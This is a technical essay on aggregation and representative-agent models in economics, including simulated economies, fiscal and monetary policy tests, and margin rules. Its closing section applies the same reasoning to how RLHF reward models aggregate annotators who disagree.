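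Some conflicts remain even when the averaging is correct. Del Canto (2020), in *Aggregate problems require aggregate solutions?*, draws on work by Christopher Carroll to compare how much of an unexpected payment people spend within a year. The share is about 4% in a representative-agent model, but many estimates from data are between 20% and 50%. The representative household has the average national wealth and can spread a windfall over many years, while a household with no savings may need the money now. Suppose half of all households spend 4% of a payment and half spend 50%. If a government gives every household the same amount, 27% of the money will be spent, but if it chooses who gets the money, the share could be anywhere from 4% to 50%. Carroll (2012) considers it a bedrock principle of consumption theory that nobody can explain total spending without knowing how circumstances differ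 across households.

### What aggregate data do well

Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches made the best-known case for aggregate data in *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), which Shumway and Davis (2001) list among the prominent empirical works on aggregation. Grunfeld and Griliches pointed out that an equation for the total may predict the total better than the sum of the individual predictions if the individual equations are wrong or the individual data are poor. Someone who knew the correct equation for every household or firm could never do worse by using them all, but nobody knows the correct equations. Their examples included investment by large American companies.

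Measurement error can make a regression on totals more accurate than one across households. Suppose 100 households have an average income of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a survey gets each income wrong by a random amount that also has a standard deviation of 20. Half of the variance in recorded incomes is then noise, and a simple regression across the households gives an estimate of only half the true effect of income on spending. When the incomes are added up, the errors mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 200, or 2% of the total income of 10,000. If total income moves by much more than that over the years, a regression on totals gives an estimate of nearly the whole effect. The same applies to influences left out of the household equations, such as illness or a broken boiler, as long as they don't affect everyone at once.

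The argument is sound, but it is about predicting totals. It doesn't show that the aggregate equation describes any household, and it doesn't cover errors that all go in the same direction, such as those caused by a steady rise in inequality.

A second defence is that aggregate purchases rarely contradict one another. Hal Varian, for example, found no violations of revealed preference in American consumption totals for 1947–1978. The revealed-preference test is much weaker than the tests behind Deaton and Muellbauer's rejections, which explains the apparent conflict. It finds a contradiction only if, in each of two years, the country could have afforded what it bought in the other. When incomes grow steadily and relative prices change slowly, the country can afford last year's purchases this year but could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, so almost any pattern of spending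 passes.

Growth in consumption can easily hide a violation of the weak axiom like the one in C and D's totals. At the earlier prices, their later purchases would have cost 6.4 out of an income of 8. If those purchases had been just over 25% larger, in the same proportions, they would have cost more than 8, and the totals would have satisfied the axiom. A rich country's consumption can grow that much in a decade, and over the same period relative prices for broad categories of goods seldom change by the factor of four that C and D faced. The lack of violations in aggregate data is therefore what we would expect whether or not a representative consumer exists.

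### Supermarket scanners and merger cases

Shops and market-research companies now record what individual households buy and the price they pay for each item. *Demand Analysis with Many Prices* (Chernozhukov, Hausman and Newey, 2019) used such records to study the effect of a higher price for soda. It estimated the effect once by comparing different households, and once by following each household over time and averaging the separate household estimates. The second method gave much smaller price elasticities. One possible reason is that shoppers who care most about price look hardest for bargains, so the price a household pays depends partly on its tastes. Comparing households would then confuse the effect of price with differences in taste. Household data therefore do not automatically solve the problem of heterogeneity, although the estimated welfare cost of higher soda prices depended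 less on the choice of method.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also treat buying nothing as a choice. Many households would never buy soda, alcohol or tobacco at any realistic price. Models that give everyone the same tastes have to attribute each zero purchase to a random disturbance, while their approach allows for people who don't want the product.

Price sensitivity also varies with income. *Pricing Inequality* (Mongey, 2023) cites a finding by Auer and co-authors that poorer households switched between products more readily than richer ones when a currency unexpectedly rose in value. The total response to a price rise therefore depends on who the customers are. If a shop loses its poorer customers, its remaining customers are less price-sensitive on average, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

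Economists who have only market-level sales can add some information about individual consumers without a full survey. *Incorporating Micro Data into Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP* (Conlon and Gortmaker, 2023) presents software that combines sales figures with consumer data ranging from a few summary statistics to complete surveys. In simulations and real examples, the extra data could improve the estimates substantially, and well-chosen summary statistics were particularly useful.

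Merger cases show why economists still rely on the model of a single consumer. To predict how a merger will affect prices, they need to know how the price of each product affects sales of every other. In Lozada's example of 135 types of breakfast cereal, even a demand system that satisfies homogeneity has at least 18,358 unknown parameters, and no data set is large enough to estimate that many. The theory of a single consumer imposes restrictions that reduce this number. Symmetry alone removes nearly half of the price effects.

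These are largely the same restrictions that Deaton and Muellbauer rejected on British totals. Lozada argues that an economist may impose them if the data cover all of each household's spending, because the restrictions then apply to each household separately. Otherwise the economist must first defend one of the aggregation theorems. Even that isn't enough if the data cover only a few products, as they usually do in merger cases. If the economist knew each household's income, they could still impose symmetry and negative semidefiniteness, but not homogeneity. Lozada considers none of the restrictions justified without those incomes, and the economist still can't obtain the 18,358 numbers.

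## Simulated economies in which the true population is known

Household surveys show that real people don't meet the conditions for exact aggregation, but nobody can observe how a country would have behaved under a different tax law. Some economists therefore simulate economies. They program a large population of households with known tastes, let them work, save and trade under one policy, and add up the results into totals like those in national accounts. They then fit a representative household to the totals and use it to predict the effect of a new policy. Finally, they simulate the new policy and compare the result with the prediction.

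An economist can simulate the same economy under two policies and give every household the same luck in both runs, so that only the policy differs. The economist also knows what the population lacks. For example, if the simulated households never change their tastes but the single household fitted to them seems to, the apparent change must come from the fitting. But the size of any error depends on the economy the economist chose to build. If the simulated households are more equal than real ones, or have different kinds of jobs, the errors may be smaller or larger than in a real economy.

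### The Lucas critique

Most of these experiments respond to an argument that Robert Lucas made in 1976. Suppose that incomes usually rise or fall for only a year at a time. People save most of a temporary gain, so an economist finds that they spend 10% of any increase in income. The government then cuts taxes permanently, and people spend nearly all of the extra money. They had spent only 10% of earlier gains because they expected those gains to be temporary, and the policy changed what they expected. Lucas argued that economists can't trust relationships estimated from past behavior, like this one between income and spending, when they evaluate new policies.

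Many economists responded by trying to estimate tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changes (policy invariance). *A Skeptical Note on the New Econometrics* (1983) observes that supporters of this approach generally treated economy-wide prices and quantities as the choices of representative consumers and firms. The approach led to today's dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which economists widely use to study monetary and fiscal policy.

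John Geweke pointed out in 1985 that these models still rely on an untested assumption when they are used with aggregate data to evaluate a policy. They assume that individual choices will add up to totals in the same way after the policy changes. The fitted food share for A and B, for example, looks like a taste but changes when income moves between them. Kirman reports that Geweke built an example in which a representative-agent model gives the wrong effect for production subsidies. In *The Lucas Critique and Representative Agents* (2023), Skott accepted Lucas's criticism but called the representative-agent response to it an "abject failure", partly because of the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

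### Margin requirements

Kirman's example of margin requirements comes from Kupiec and Sharpe's *Animal Spirits, Margin Requirements, and Stock Price Volatility* (1991). They modelled successive generations of investors who differ in their willingness to bear risk, in proportions that change at random. They found that a limit on borrowing to buy shares can make prices either more or less volatile, depending on which investors cause the swings in the market's average willingness to bear risk.

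A simpler model shows why. Suppose there is one share per investor, and an investor with risk tolerance t wants to hold t × (100 − p) / 30 shares when the price is p. Total demand depends only on average tolerance, so a single investor with the average tolerance represents the market exactly. If the average is 3 in good times and 2 in bad times, the price is 90 in good times and 85 in bad.

Two different populations could produce these prices. In the first, everyone has a risk tolerance of 2 in bad times, but half of them have a tolerance of 4 in good times. In the second, everyone has a tolerance of 3 in good times, but half of them have a tolerance of 1 in bad times. Now suppose a margin rule prevents anyone from holding more than 1.1 shares.

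In the first population, the rule matters only in good times, when the bolder investors would like 1.33 shares each. The others must hold 0.9 shares each instead of 0.67, which they will do only if the price falls to 86.5. The price gap between good and bad times shrinks from 5 to 1.5. In the second population, the rule matters only in bad times. The nervous investors must hold more shares than they want, which pushes the price down from 85 to 73 and widens the gap to 17. The representative investor always holds exactly one share and never needs to borrow, so an economist who relied on it would expect the rule to have no effect in either population.

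Guo, Wang and Wu (2009), in *Financial Leverage and Market Volatility with Diverse Beliefs*, explain Kupiec and Sharpe's result in similar terms. A margin requirement reduces volatility if it restrains investors when prices are high, and increases volatility if it restrains them when prices are low. In their own model, investors disagree about how well a company will do, and the most optimistic ones always borrow as much as they can. Stricter margin requirements reduce volatility in this model under certain conditions.

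*Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity* (Kupiec, 1997) reviewed research on real markets and found no undisputed evidence that regulators can control volatility through margin requirements. Guo and colleagues note that American requirements have been stable since the 1970s, which makes their effect hard to measure. Regulators also tend to raise requirements when markets become volatile, so a simple comparison could make a rule that reduces volatility appear to increase it.

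### A household with impossible tastes

In the margin example, the representative investor at least has sensible preferences. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built an economy whose totals seem to come from a household with preferences that make little sense. All of its real households have the same ordinary utility function:

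c^(1−σ) / (1−σ) − ψ · h^(1+γ) / (1+γ)

Here c is consumption, h is hours of work and ψ sets how unpleasant work is overall. If σ and γ are positive, each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, and each extra hour of work is more unpleasant than the one before. An and colleagues set γ to 2.5 and σ to 1, in which case the first term becomes the logarithm of c.

Each household's productivity changes at random, so households come to differ in both productivity and wealth. Markets are incomplete, meaning that households can't insure themselves against low productivity and can borrow only up to a limit. Each household either works a third of its available time or doesn't work at all. Prices are flexible, and supply equals demand in every market.

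An and colleagues generated many series of national totals and estimated σ and γ as if one household had chosen the totals. They used three conditions that such a household would satisfy. One links its hours to the current wage, and the other two concern when it consumes and when it works. They also checked the method on an economy with only one household, and ran two more economies with one feature each. These are the average estimates from samples of 640 quarters, with estimates from 160 quarters of American data for comparison.

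| Source of the totals | σ, all conditions | γ, all conditions | γ, timing of work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values for each household | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One household | 1.01 | 2.65 | 2.80 |
| Incomplete markets only | 0.86 | 2.63 | 2.83 |
| All-or-nothing work only | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Both features | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.24 |
| United States, 1964–2003 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With both features, the estimates of γ are close to zero or negative. A household with a negative γ would find each extra hour of work less unpleasant than the last, and would often work longer when wages were low. Its utility function is not concave, so the usual theory of a household balancing work against leisure does not apply. A statistical test rejected the representative household's choices in 98% of the samples of 640 quarters.

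Either feature alone causes much less bias. If households can choose their hours freely, each sets them so that ψh^γ equals the wage multiplied by c^(−σ). Adding up these choices gives almost the same equation for the totals, with an extra term that depends on how consumption varies across households. This term hardly changes over time, because most households' consumption rises and falls together. An and colleagues found that its standard deviation was only 9% of total output's.

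If work is all or nothing but households are fully insured, they all consume the same amount, and the most productive ones work. The totals then match the choices of a planner who gives every household equal weight. The planner's γ is about 0.8, which is a sensible value, but each actual household's γ is 2.5. An economist who took 0.8 as an individual household's γ would think people were three times as willing to shift their hours of work as they are.

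When both features are present, a household's decision to work depends on its savings as well as its productivity. Most households are not close to changing that decision, so we learn little from a small wage change about how they weigh work against consumption. The few that are close are different households at different times, because savings keep changing. The totals therefore don't follow any stable version of the individual equation.

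Mankiw, Rotemberg and Summers found similarly odd preferences in American data in 1985. Many economists took such findings as evidence that labour markets fail to clear, perhaps because wages adjust slowly. The simulation shows that the odd preferences can also appear when every market clears, a good example of Kirman's fourth charge. It doesn't show that American labour markets clear. An and colleagues think it plausible that aggregation errors, slow wage adjustment and real changes in preferences all play a part.

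### Six fiscal policies

Strange parameters might not matter if the fitted household still predicted well. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, tested whether it did in a similar economy with taxes. They started from US policy in 1984, which taxed wages at 29% and income from capital at 35%. Equal payments to all households made up 36% of government spending, and the rest went on purchases. The alternative policies were a lower wage tax, a higher capital tax, larger payments, and the combinations that the United States had in 1960 and 2004.

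Fiscal policy made this a demanding test. An earlier draft, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity and the Lucas Critique* (2010), explains that taxes and transfers affect the distribution of wealth more than monetary policy does. Wealth was somewhat more equally distributed in the simulated country than in the real one. The richest fifth of households owned 62% of it, compared with 76% in an American survey.

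They first fitted a representative household to totals from the economy under the 1984 policy. Following common practice, they let its willingness to work and its patience drift over time. Economists call these drifts preference shocks. The simulated households had constant tastes, and changes in technology were the only shocks to the economy as a whole. Yet preference shocks seemed to explain 38% of the variation in hours worked in a sample of 200 quarters, and 47% in one of 2,500 quarters. In actual American data, preference shocks estimated by the same method seemed to account for almost all of the variation in hours. Some economists interpret such shocks as real changes in demand that help cause recessions, but in the simulation they were entirely an aggregation error.

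An economist would not have noticed this from the simulated totals. Chang and colleagues compared the representative-household model with a statistical model that makes few assumptions about behaviour, and the evidence favoured the household model by about ten billion to one. The problem may be easier to notice in real data, since the same comparison on American data strongly favoured the statistical model.

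They then ran the economy under each alternative policy, with the same random shocks, and fitted the representative household again. Its labour-supply elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in hours when wages rise by 1%, was 2.14 under the 1984 policy, 1.44 with the lower wage tax and 3.58 with larger payments. The corresponding parameter for each actual household was always 0.4.

The elasticity changes because it depends on how many people are close to indifferent about working. Suppose 60 out of 100 people work. If a 1% wage rise persuades one more person to take a job, employment rises by 1.7%, and if it persuades two, employment rises by 3.3%. Larger payments reduced employment from 60% to 57% and left more people close to indifferent. The lower wage tax raised employment to 64% and left fewer of those still not working close to taking a job.

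The representative household's technology appeared to change too. When more people work, the newcomers are less productive on average than those who already had jobs, so output per worker falls. Under the 1960 policy, employment rose to 66% and the fitted model's productivity was about 4% lower, although the true technology had not changed.

Chang and colleagues measured how much these shifts matter by predicting each policy's long-run effect with the household fitted to 200 quarters of data under the 1984 policy. Each prediction is a range that should contain the true effect 90% of the time if the model is right. All effects are percentages, and the welfare effect is the change in everyone's consumption, in every period, that would be worth as much as the policy on average.

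| New policy | Hours, true | Hours, predicted | Welfare, true | Welfare, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut to 22% | 6.06 | 2.96 to 3.15 | 4.51 | 6.60 to 6.68 |
| Capital tax raised to 47% | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.28 | −2.61 | −3.52 to −3.25 |
| Payments raised to 50% of spending | −5.45 | −3.22 to −3.04 | 5.80 | 3.10 to 3.18 |
| 1960 policy | 9.44 | 5.18 to 5.51 | −3.09 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
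| 2004 policy | −0.21 | −0.21 to −0.20 | 4.07 | 3.75 to 3.79 |

Almost all of the true effects lie outside the predicted ranges. After the wage tax cut, hours rise about twice as much as predicted, and the error is about 15 times the width of the predicted range. The predicted ranking of the policies is also wrong. The fitted household gains most from the wage tax cut, while the simulated population gains most from larger payments. The model predicts a slight gain from the 1960 policy, which is the worst of the five for the population.

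Larger payments protect simulated households that might lose their earnings and can't buy insurance, because the payments arrive whatever happens. These households also need to save less for emergencies. The representative household has the average wealth and never suffers a personal misfortune, so it gains little from this protection.

The fitted model's predictions for output do not account for changes in who works. For both the wage tax cut and the larger payments, it predicts that output will change by the same percentage as hours. In the simulated economy, larger payments reduce hours by 5.45% but output by only 2.19%, because the people who stop working are the less productive ones.

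A model can have stable parameters and still give inaccurate predictions. The higher capital tax hardly changed the fitted parameters, and Chang and colleagues found its effects the easiest to predict of the three single changes, but the fitted household still overstates the fall in output, at about 4% instead of 2.9%. In the long run, it saves less until the after-tax return on capital is back at its original level. The simulated households also save for emergencies, so they accept a slightly lower return (2.52% a year instead of 2.60%), and their capital stock falls by less.

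The welfare figures compare only long-run outcomes and leave out the years of adjustment. They also give government purchases no value, which favors any policy that spends less on purchases and more on payments. This affects how the policies rank, but it can't explain the prediction errors, because purchases have no value for the fitted household either.

Chang and colleagues tried to make the prediction ranges better reflect uncertainty by allowing the parameters to shift when policy changes. The wider ranges contained the true effects on consumption and output for the two policies they checked, but not the effects on hours and welfare. The shifts they allowed were small. For the labour-supply elasticity, the standard deviation of the shift was 0.09, while the actual changes were 0.70 and 1.44. Estimating more realistic shifts would require data from several past policies, and the resulting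 ranges might be too wide to help a government choose between policies.

The fitted elasticity also varied less when the researchers weighted each hour of work by the worker's productivity, ranging from 0.54 to 0.80 across the three policies they reported. Statistics offices can't easily make this adjustment, because education, age and other recorded characteristics explain less than half of the differences in wages. Letting people choose their hours freely kept the elasticity between 0.37 and 0.38, but this is possible only in a simulation.

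Later work suggests that the results also depend on how the simulated government taxes and pays different households. In Chang and colleagues' economy, everyone receives the same payment. *Heterogeneity, Transfer Progressivity, and Business Cycles* uses American data on welfare programmes to model taxes and payments that favour poorer households. Employment and wages move considerably differently in this economy than in versions with equal payments, no payments or a single type of household. The particular errors in the table may therefore not apply to the United States.

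### When the average is enough

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith reached a more favourable result in 1998. The households in their economy face unemployment and can't fully insure against it, so some become much richer than others. To plan their saving, households must forecast wages and interest rates, which in principle depend on every household's wealth. Krusell and Smith let them use only average wealth. A forecasting rule based on average capital explained 99.9998% of the variation in next period's capital, so knowing more about the distribution would barely have improved the forecasts. Krusell and Smith called this result approximate aggregation.

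The explanation is close to Gorman's parallel lines. Preston and Roca (2006) solved the same model by a different method and found that each household's saving is almost linear in its own capital. The lines bend for households near the borrowing limit, but these households own so little that they barely affect the total. Households also save for emergencies to stay away from the limit.

Krusell and Smith's finding that average wealth is enough to forecast prices doesn't guarantee that a representative household with sensible tastes could have chosen the economy's totals. An and colleagues used the same forecasting method in their economy with both features. Average capital explained 99.7% of the variation in wages and 98.8% of the variation in interest rates, even though the representative household for that economy had a γ of about zero.

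The result also depends on the population. When Krusell and Smith made some households more patient than others, the distribution of wealth became more realistic, and total consumption departed significantly from what the permanent income hypothesis implies for a single household.

A representative-agent model may be better than the alternatives even when it is wrong. Reiter (1996), in *A Note on Aggregation and the Lucas Critique*, simulated households with different tastes and incomes and fitted three models to their total consumption. The first had a representative agent with rational expectations, the second was a simple version of the permanent income hypothesis, and the third was a purely statistical forecast. All three did about equally well while conditions were stable, but when the pattern of incomes changed, only the representative-agent model never gave completely wrong forecasts.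 Its agent at least adjusted its behaviour to the new incomes, as Lucas had recommended.

A model can also be useful for choosing policy when its parameters shift. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, simulated an economy in which firms pay a cost to change their prices, so each firm's decision depends on when it last changed them. The central bank used a simpler model, in which every firm has the same fixed chance of changing its price each period. Some of this model's parameters changed with monetary policy, but policies chosen with it still led to good outcomes. The size of the shifts depends on the errors in the central bank's model. Yagihashi (2011) repeated the exercise with errors about how credit affects the economy and found large shifts.

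### Monetary and fiscal policy with unequal households

Since the 2010s, many macroeconomists have put unequal households into the models that central banks use. The best-known example is a 2018 paper by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Gianluca Violante on what happens when a central bank cuts interest rates. In the standard model, nearly all of the rise in consumption comes from the representative household spending sooner because saving pays less. In their model, most of it comes from firms hiring more people, who spend their extra earnings. Many households have little money they can easily spend, so they respond weakly to interest rates and strongly to income.

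These two differences push total spending in opposite directions, which helps explain why both kinds of model gave monetary policy a similar overall effect in Auclert and colleagues' review. But the models can have different implications for what else a government should do. A rate cut also reduces the interest the government pays on its debt, and Kaplan, Moll and Violante found that the cut's effect on the economy depends heavily on how the government uses the savings. In the standard model, it makes little difference whether the government cuts taxes now or later, because the representative household can move its spending freely between years.

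Cochrane (2023) doubts that information about inequality has so far helped economists much in forecasting or understanding the economy as a whole. Cochrane argues that economists have studied differences among firms and households for decades, and that these differences have never seemed to matter much. A representative-agent theorem can rest on false assumptions and still be a good approximation. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence on ordinary forecasts, and it fits Krusell and Smith's result. It is less convincing for policies that deliberately change who has money or who works, as the experiments with wage taxes and payments show.

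The two kinds of model differ most clearly when the government borrows. Suppose it borrows to give every household 100 and will raise taxes later to repay the debt. A representative household that expects those taxes saves the whole 100, so the policy has no effect. A household with no savings may spend it immediately. The gap between the models is much smaller when the government raises the money through taxes at once, because households then have no extra money to spend.

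A single representative agent is therefore often adequate for modeling changes that affect most people similarly and that people can respond to gradually, such as an economy-wide change in productivity or interest rates. It can also give a rough estimate for a tax on capital. It is a poor choice for cash payments, changes in the wage tax that draw people into work, deficits, or any policy meant to protect people from individual bad luck. Even for interest rates, it can show only the total effect, not which households gain.

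Some economists use two agents as a compromise. One type of household spends all its income as it arrives, and the other plans ahead like the usual representative agent. Davide Debortoli and Jordi Galí showed that such a model can closely match how total output responds to monetary policy in a model with many kinds of household. The two-agent model is much easier to solve and understand.

A two-agent model can still fail if the timing of spending matters. Suppose households spend 27% of a payment in the first year. The model can match this if 24% of households spend everything and the rest spend 4% of their share. In the second year, the first group has nothing left, so total spending falls to about 3% of the payment. But if every household actually spends 27% of whatever remains each year, second-year spending is about 20% of the payment. In that case, an economist who fitted the two-agent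 model to the first year alone would miss most of the later spending.

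## Theorems on what one reward model learns from people who disagree

Computer scientists can test reward models mathematically, much as economists test representative households in simulated economies. They assume a population with known preferences and unlimited comparisons, then derive the scores the standard fit produces. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person those scores describe a "mythical user".

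### The Borda theorem

Suppose developers have n candidate responses to one prompt, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y wins. An unrestricted fit gives each response its own score, whatever scores the others get. It chooses the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For response y, this means

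Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_{z≠y} P(y, z)

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for y, and the right side is the sum of the actual win rates. Dividing the right side by n − 1 gives y's Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers y to a random alternative.

To finish the proof, we add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for every response. Since f is strictly increasing, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

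Ernst Zermelo published the equality between predicted and actual wins in a 1929 paper on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the theorem for RLHF. Their version includes a small penalty on large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. They also point out that the theorem covers anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the model, including differences between people and whether an annotator was looking for helpfulness or harmlessness.

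### A third response can change the winner

Suppose 55% of annotators rank A above B and B above C, while the other 45% rank B above C and C above A. If developers collect only comparisons of A and B, A wins 55% of them, and its fitted score is 0.20 higher than B's.

Now the developers add C to the comparisons. A still beats B 55% of the time, and beats C just as often. But everyone prefers B to C, so B always beats C.

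| Response | Wins against the other two | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% and 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% and 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% and 0% | 0.225 | −0.99 |

The fitted model now ranks B above A, although nobody has changed their mind. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. The last stage of RLHF would enlarge the difference. If A and B start out equally likely and the tilt strength is 10, the trained model would produce A about seven times as often as B before C joins the comparisons, and B about 200 times as often as A afterwards. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which three out of five people like blue best, but red wins once green is an option.

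There is a case for choosing B, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are acceptable to many people over those with intense but narrower support, and they report the usual complaint that this rewards blandness. Including C even gives some information about strength of feeling, because it shows that 45% of people put two responses above A. But this measure is crude, since it depends on which responses the developers happened to include.

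People can also manipulate the result. If the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda scores would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win. Developers can also change the winner unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues note that many of them replace split judgements with the majority's answer before fitting. This replaces Borda with Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats. A would win under that rule because it beats both B and C.

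This dependence on the candidates is a practical problem because developers usually get candidate responses from a language model, which may phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose the candidates include nine versions of A, so alike that annotators split evenly between any two of them. Each version then has a Borda score of 0.51, while B's falls to 0.505, so the extra paraphrases put A ahead again.

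*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a remedy that Halpern and colleagues set out in detail. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. The nine versions of A then share roughly the weight that one would have had, and B wins, as it did with three responses. Developers still have to decide how to measure closeness. The guarantee also assumes that win rates change gradually as responses become less alike, so it doesn't cover cases such as C being a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that loses to it every time.

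### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A few users need the information badly. Suppose that, compared with an answer that includes the information, an answer without it is worth +1 to 70% of users and −3 to the other 30%. The mean is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so leaving out the information makes users worse off on average.

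If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values, the first group picks the shorter answer 73% of the time and the second group picks it 5% of the time. The shorter answer wins 52.6% of comparisons overall, so its fitted score is about +0.10. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses examples of this form to show that the error can be arbitrarily large. If the 30% valued the answer at −100, the mean would be −29.3, but the fitted score would still be about +0.05. The score changes so little because people who already reject an answer 95% of the time can't reject it much more often.

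The same thing happens when people always choose the response they like better. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses, then averages the percentiles. A person's lowest-ranked response therefore counts the same whether they find it disastrous or only slightly worse than the rest. The fitted ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each. But the two rankings can differ even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the larger group values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the smaller group at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.55, 0.145 and 0.045, in the same order as the majority's preferences,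 but B still has the highest Borda score.

Average utility also has problems. In the Bradley–Terry model, a value of −3 means only that someone chooses very consistently. For example, a person might always pick the shorter of two answers but hardly care which one they get. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it could be dangerous to give a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences.

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how much weight each person gets. They suppose that each response has a list of numerical features, and that a person's utility is the sum of the features multiplied by that person's own weights, θ. Let x be the difference in features between two responses. When developers fit a single set of weights θ̂ to everyone's choices, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

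E[σ(x·θ̂) x] = E[σ(x·θ) x]

where the left side averages over comparisons, and the right side over both comparisons and people. If x follows a bell curve centred on zero with covariance matrix V, integration by parts turns E[σ(x·θ) x] for any one person into w(θ) · Vθ, where w(θ) is the average of σ′(x·θ) over comparisons. Doing this on both sides and cancelling V leaves

w(θ̂) · θ̂ = E[w(θ) · θ]

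So the fitted weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of people's preferences. The slope σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), which is ¼ when someone is undecided and close to zero when they are nearly certain, so people with strong preferences get less weight.

Suppose there is only one feature, and its differences have a standard deviation of 1. If 70% of people have θ = 1 and 30% have θ = −3, their weights w are about 0.207 and 0.115. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.115 × 3, or about +0.04, while the true mean is −0.2. As the strength of a preference (the size of θ) grows, w shrinks only in proportion, so strength times weight levels off. It is 0.21 at a strength of 1 and 0.34 at a strength of 3, and it can never exceed 0.40. Someone with a strength of 1,000 therefore has about twice the influence of someone with a strength of 1. The formula doesn't support Aouad and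 colleagues' conclusion that people with the most extreme preferences are ignored in the limit.

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with a count of how often the reward model disagrees with the annotators, which they call the sign estimator. The count ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so the best-fitting reward matches the majority on each pair wherever it can. They prove that this ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Under symmetry, the response with higher average utility never gets a minority of the votes. Economists often assume symmetry when they model varied tastes, and the sign estimator also did better than the standard fit in simulations that didn't assume it. But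 it fails for the chatbot, where 70% of users are 1.2 above the average and 30% are 2.8 below it. The shorter answer wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would rank it higher too.

Developers can also fit a reward to demonstrations, which averages people in a similar way. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a course of action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is usually a weighted sum of features. The best-fitting weights make the model's average feature values match those in the demonstrations. Suppose half the drivers in a data set pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half pass it on the right (+1), and the only feature is their position on the road. The average position is 0, so the fitted weight is 0. A model that can choose −1, 0 or +1 then drives straight at the obstacle a third of the time, which no demonstrator did.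 Adding a feature that recorded collisions would prevent this, but the model would still have no preference between left and right, although every driver had one.

### When the reward contradicts everyone

If everyone prefers response y to response z, the unrestricted fit ranks y above z. Anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it, so y wins at least as often as z against every other response. Since y also always beats z, its Borda score is higher.

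Real reward models are restricted because they have to score responses that no annotator has seen. They calculate scores from features, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that unanimity can fail for such models. Their theorem covers rewards that are linear in fixed features and nearly every convex loss that developers might use, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

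Their construction has two features, which here are length and politeness. Response a has a length of 2 and a politeness of 1, b has 1 and 1, and c has 0 and 0. Most annotators, say 60%, value length and politeness equally, so they prefer a to b and b to c. The other 40% want short answers and don't care about politeness, so their ranking is the reverse. The best-fitting scores rise in equal steps of about 0.27 from c to b to a. Length also rises in equal steps, so length alone fits the scores, and the fitted reward is about 0.27 times length plus 0 times politeness.

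Suppose each response has a near-copy, which leaves the balance between the three unchanged. The copy of c is very slightly shorter and more polite, with a length feature of −0.001 and a politeness feature of 0.002. The majority prefers the copy because it gains more in politeness than it loses in length, and the minority prefers it because it is shorter. Everyone prefers the copy, but the fitted reward gives it a lower score than c because that reward depends almost entirely on length.

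The developers did collect comparisons of c and its copy, and the annotators were unanimous. But the two responses are so similar that getting their order wrong hardly affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that because annotators disagree about a, b and c, large score differences between those responses increase the loss, which keeps the weights small. The fit then uses those weights where they reduce the loss most, on comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. The problem is different in Jerison's examples, where the representative consumer reproduces total demand perfectly but has preferences that conflict with everyone's.

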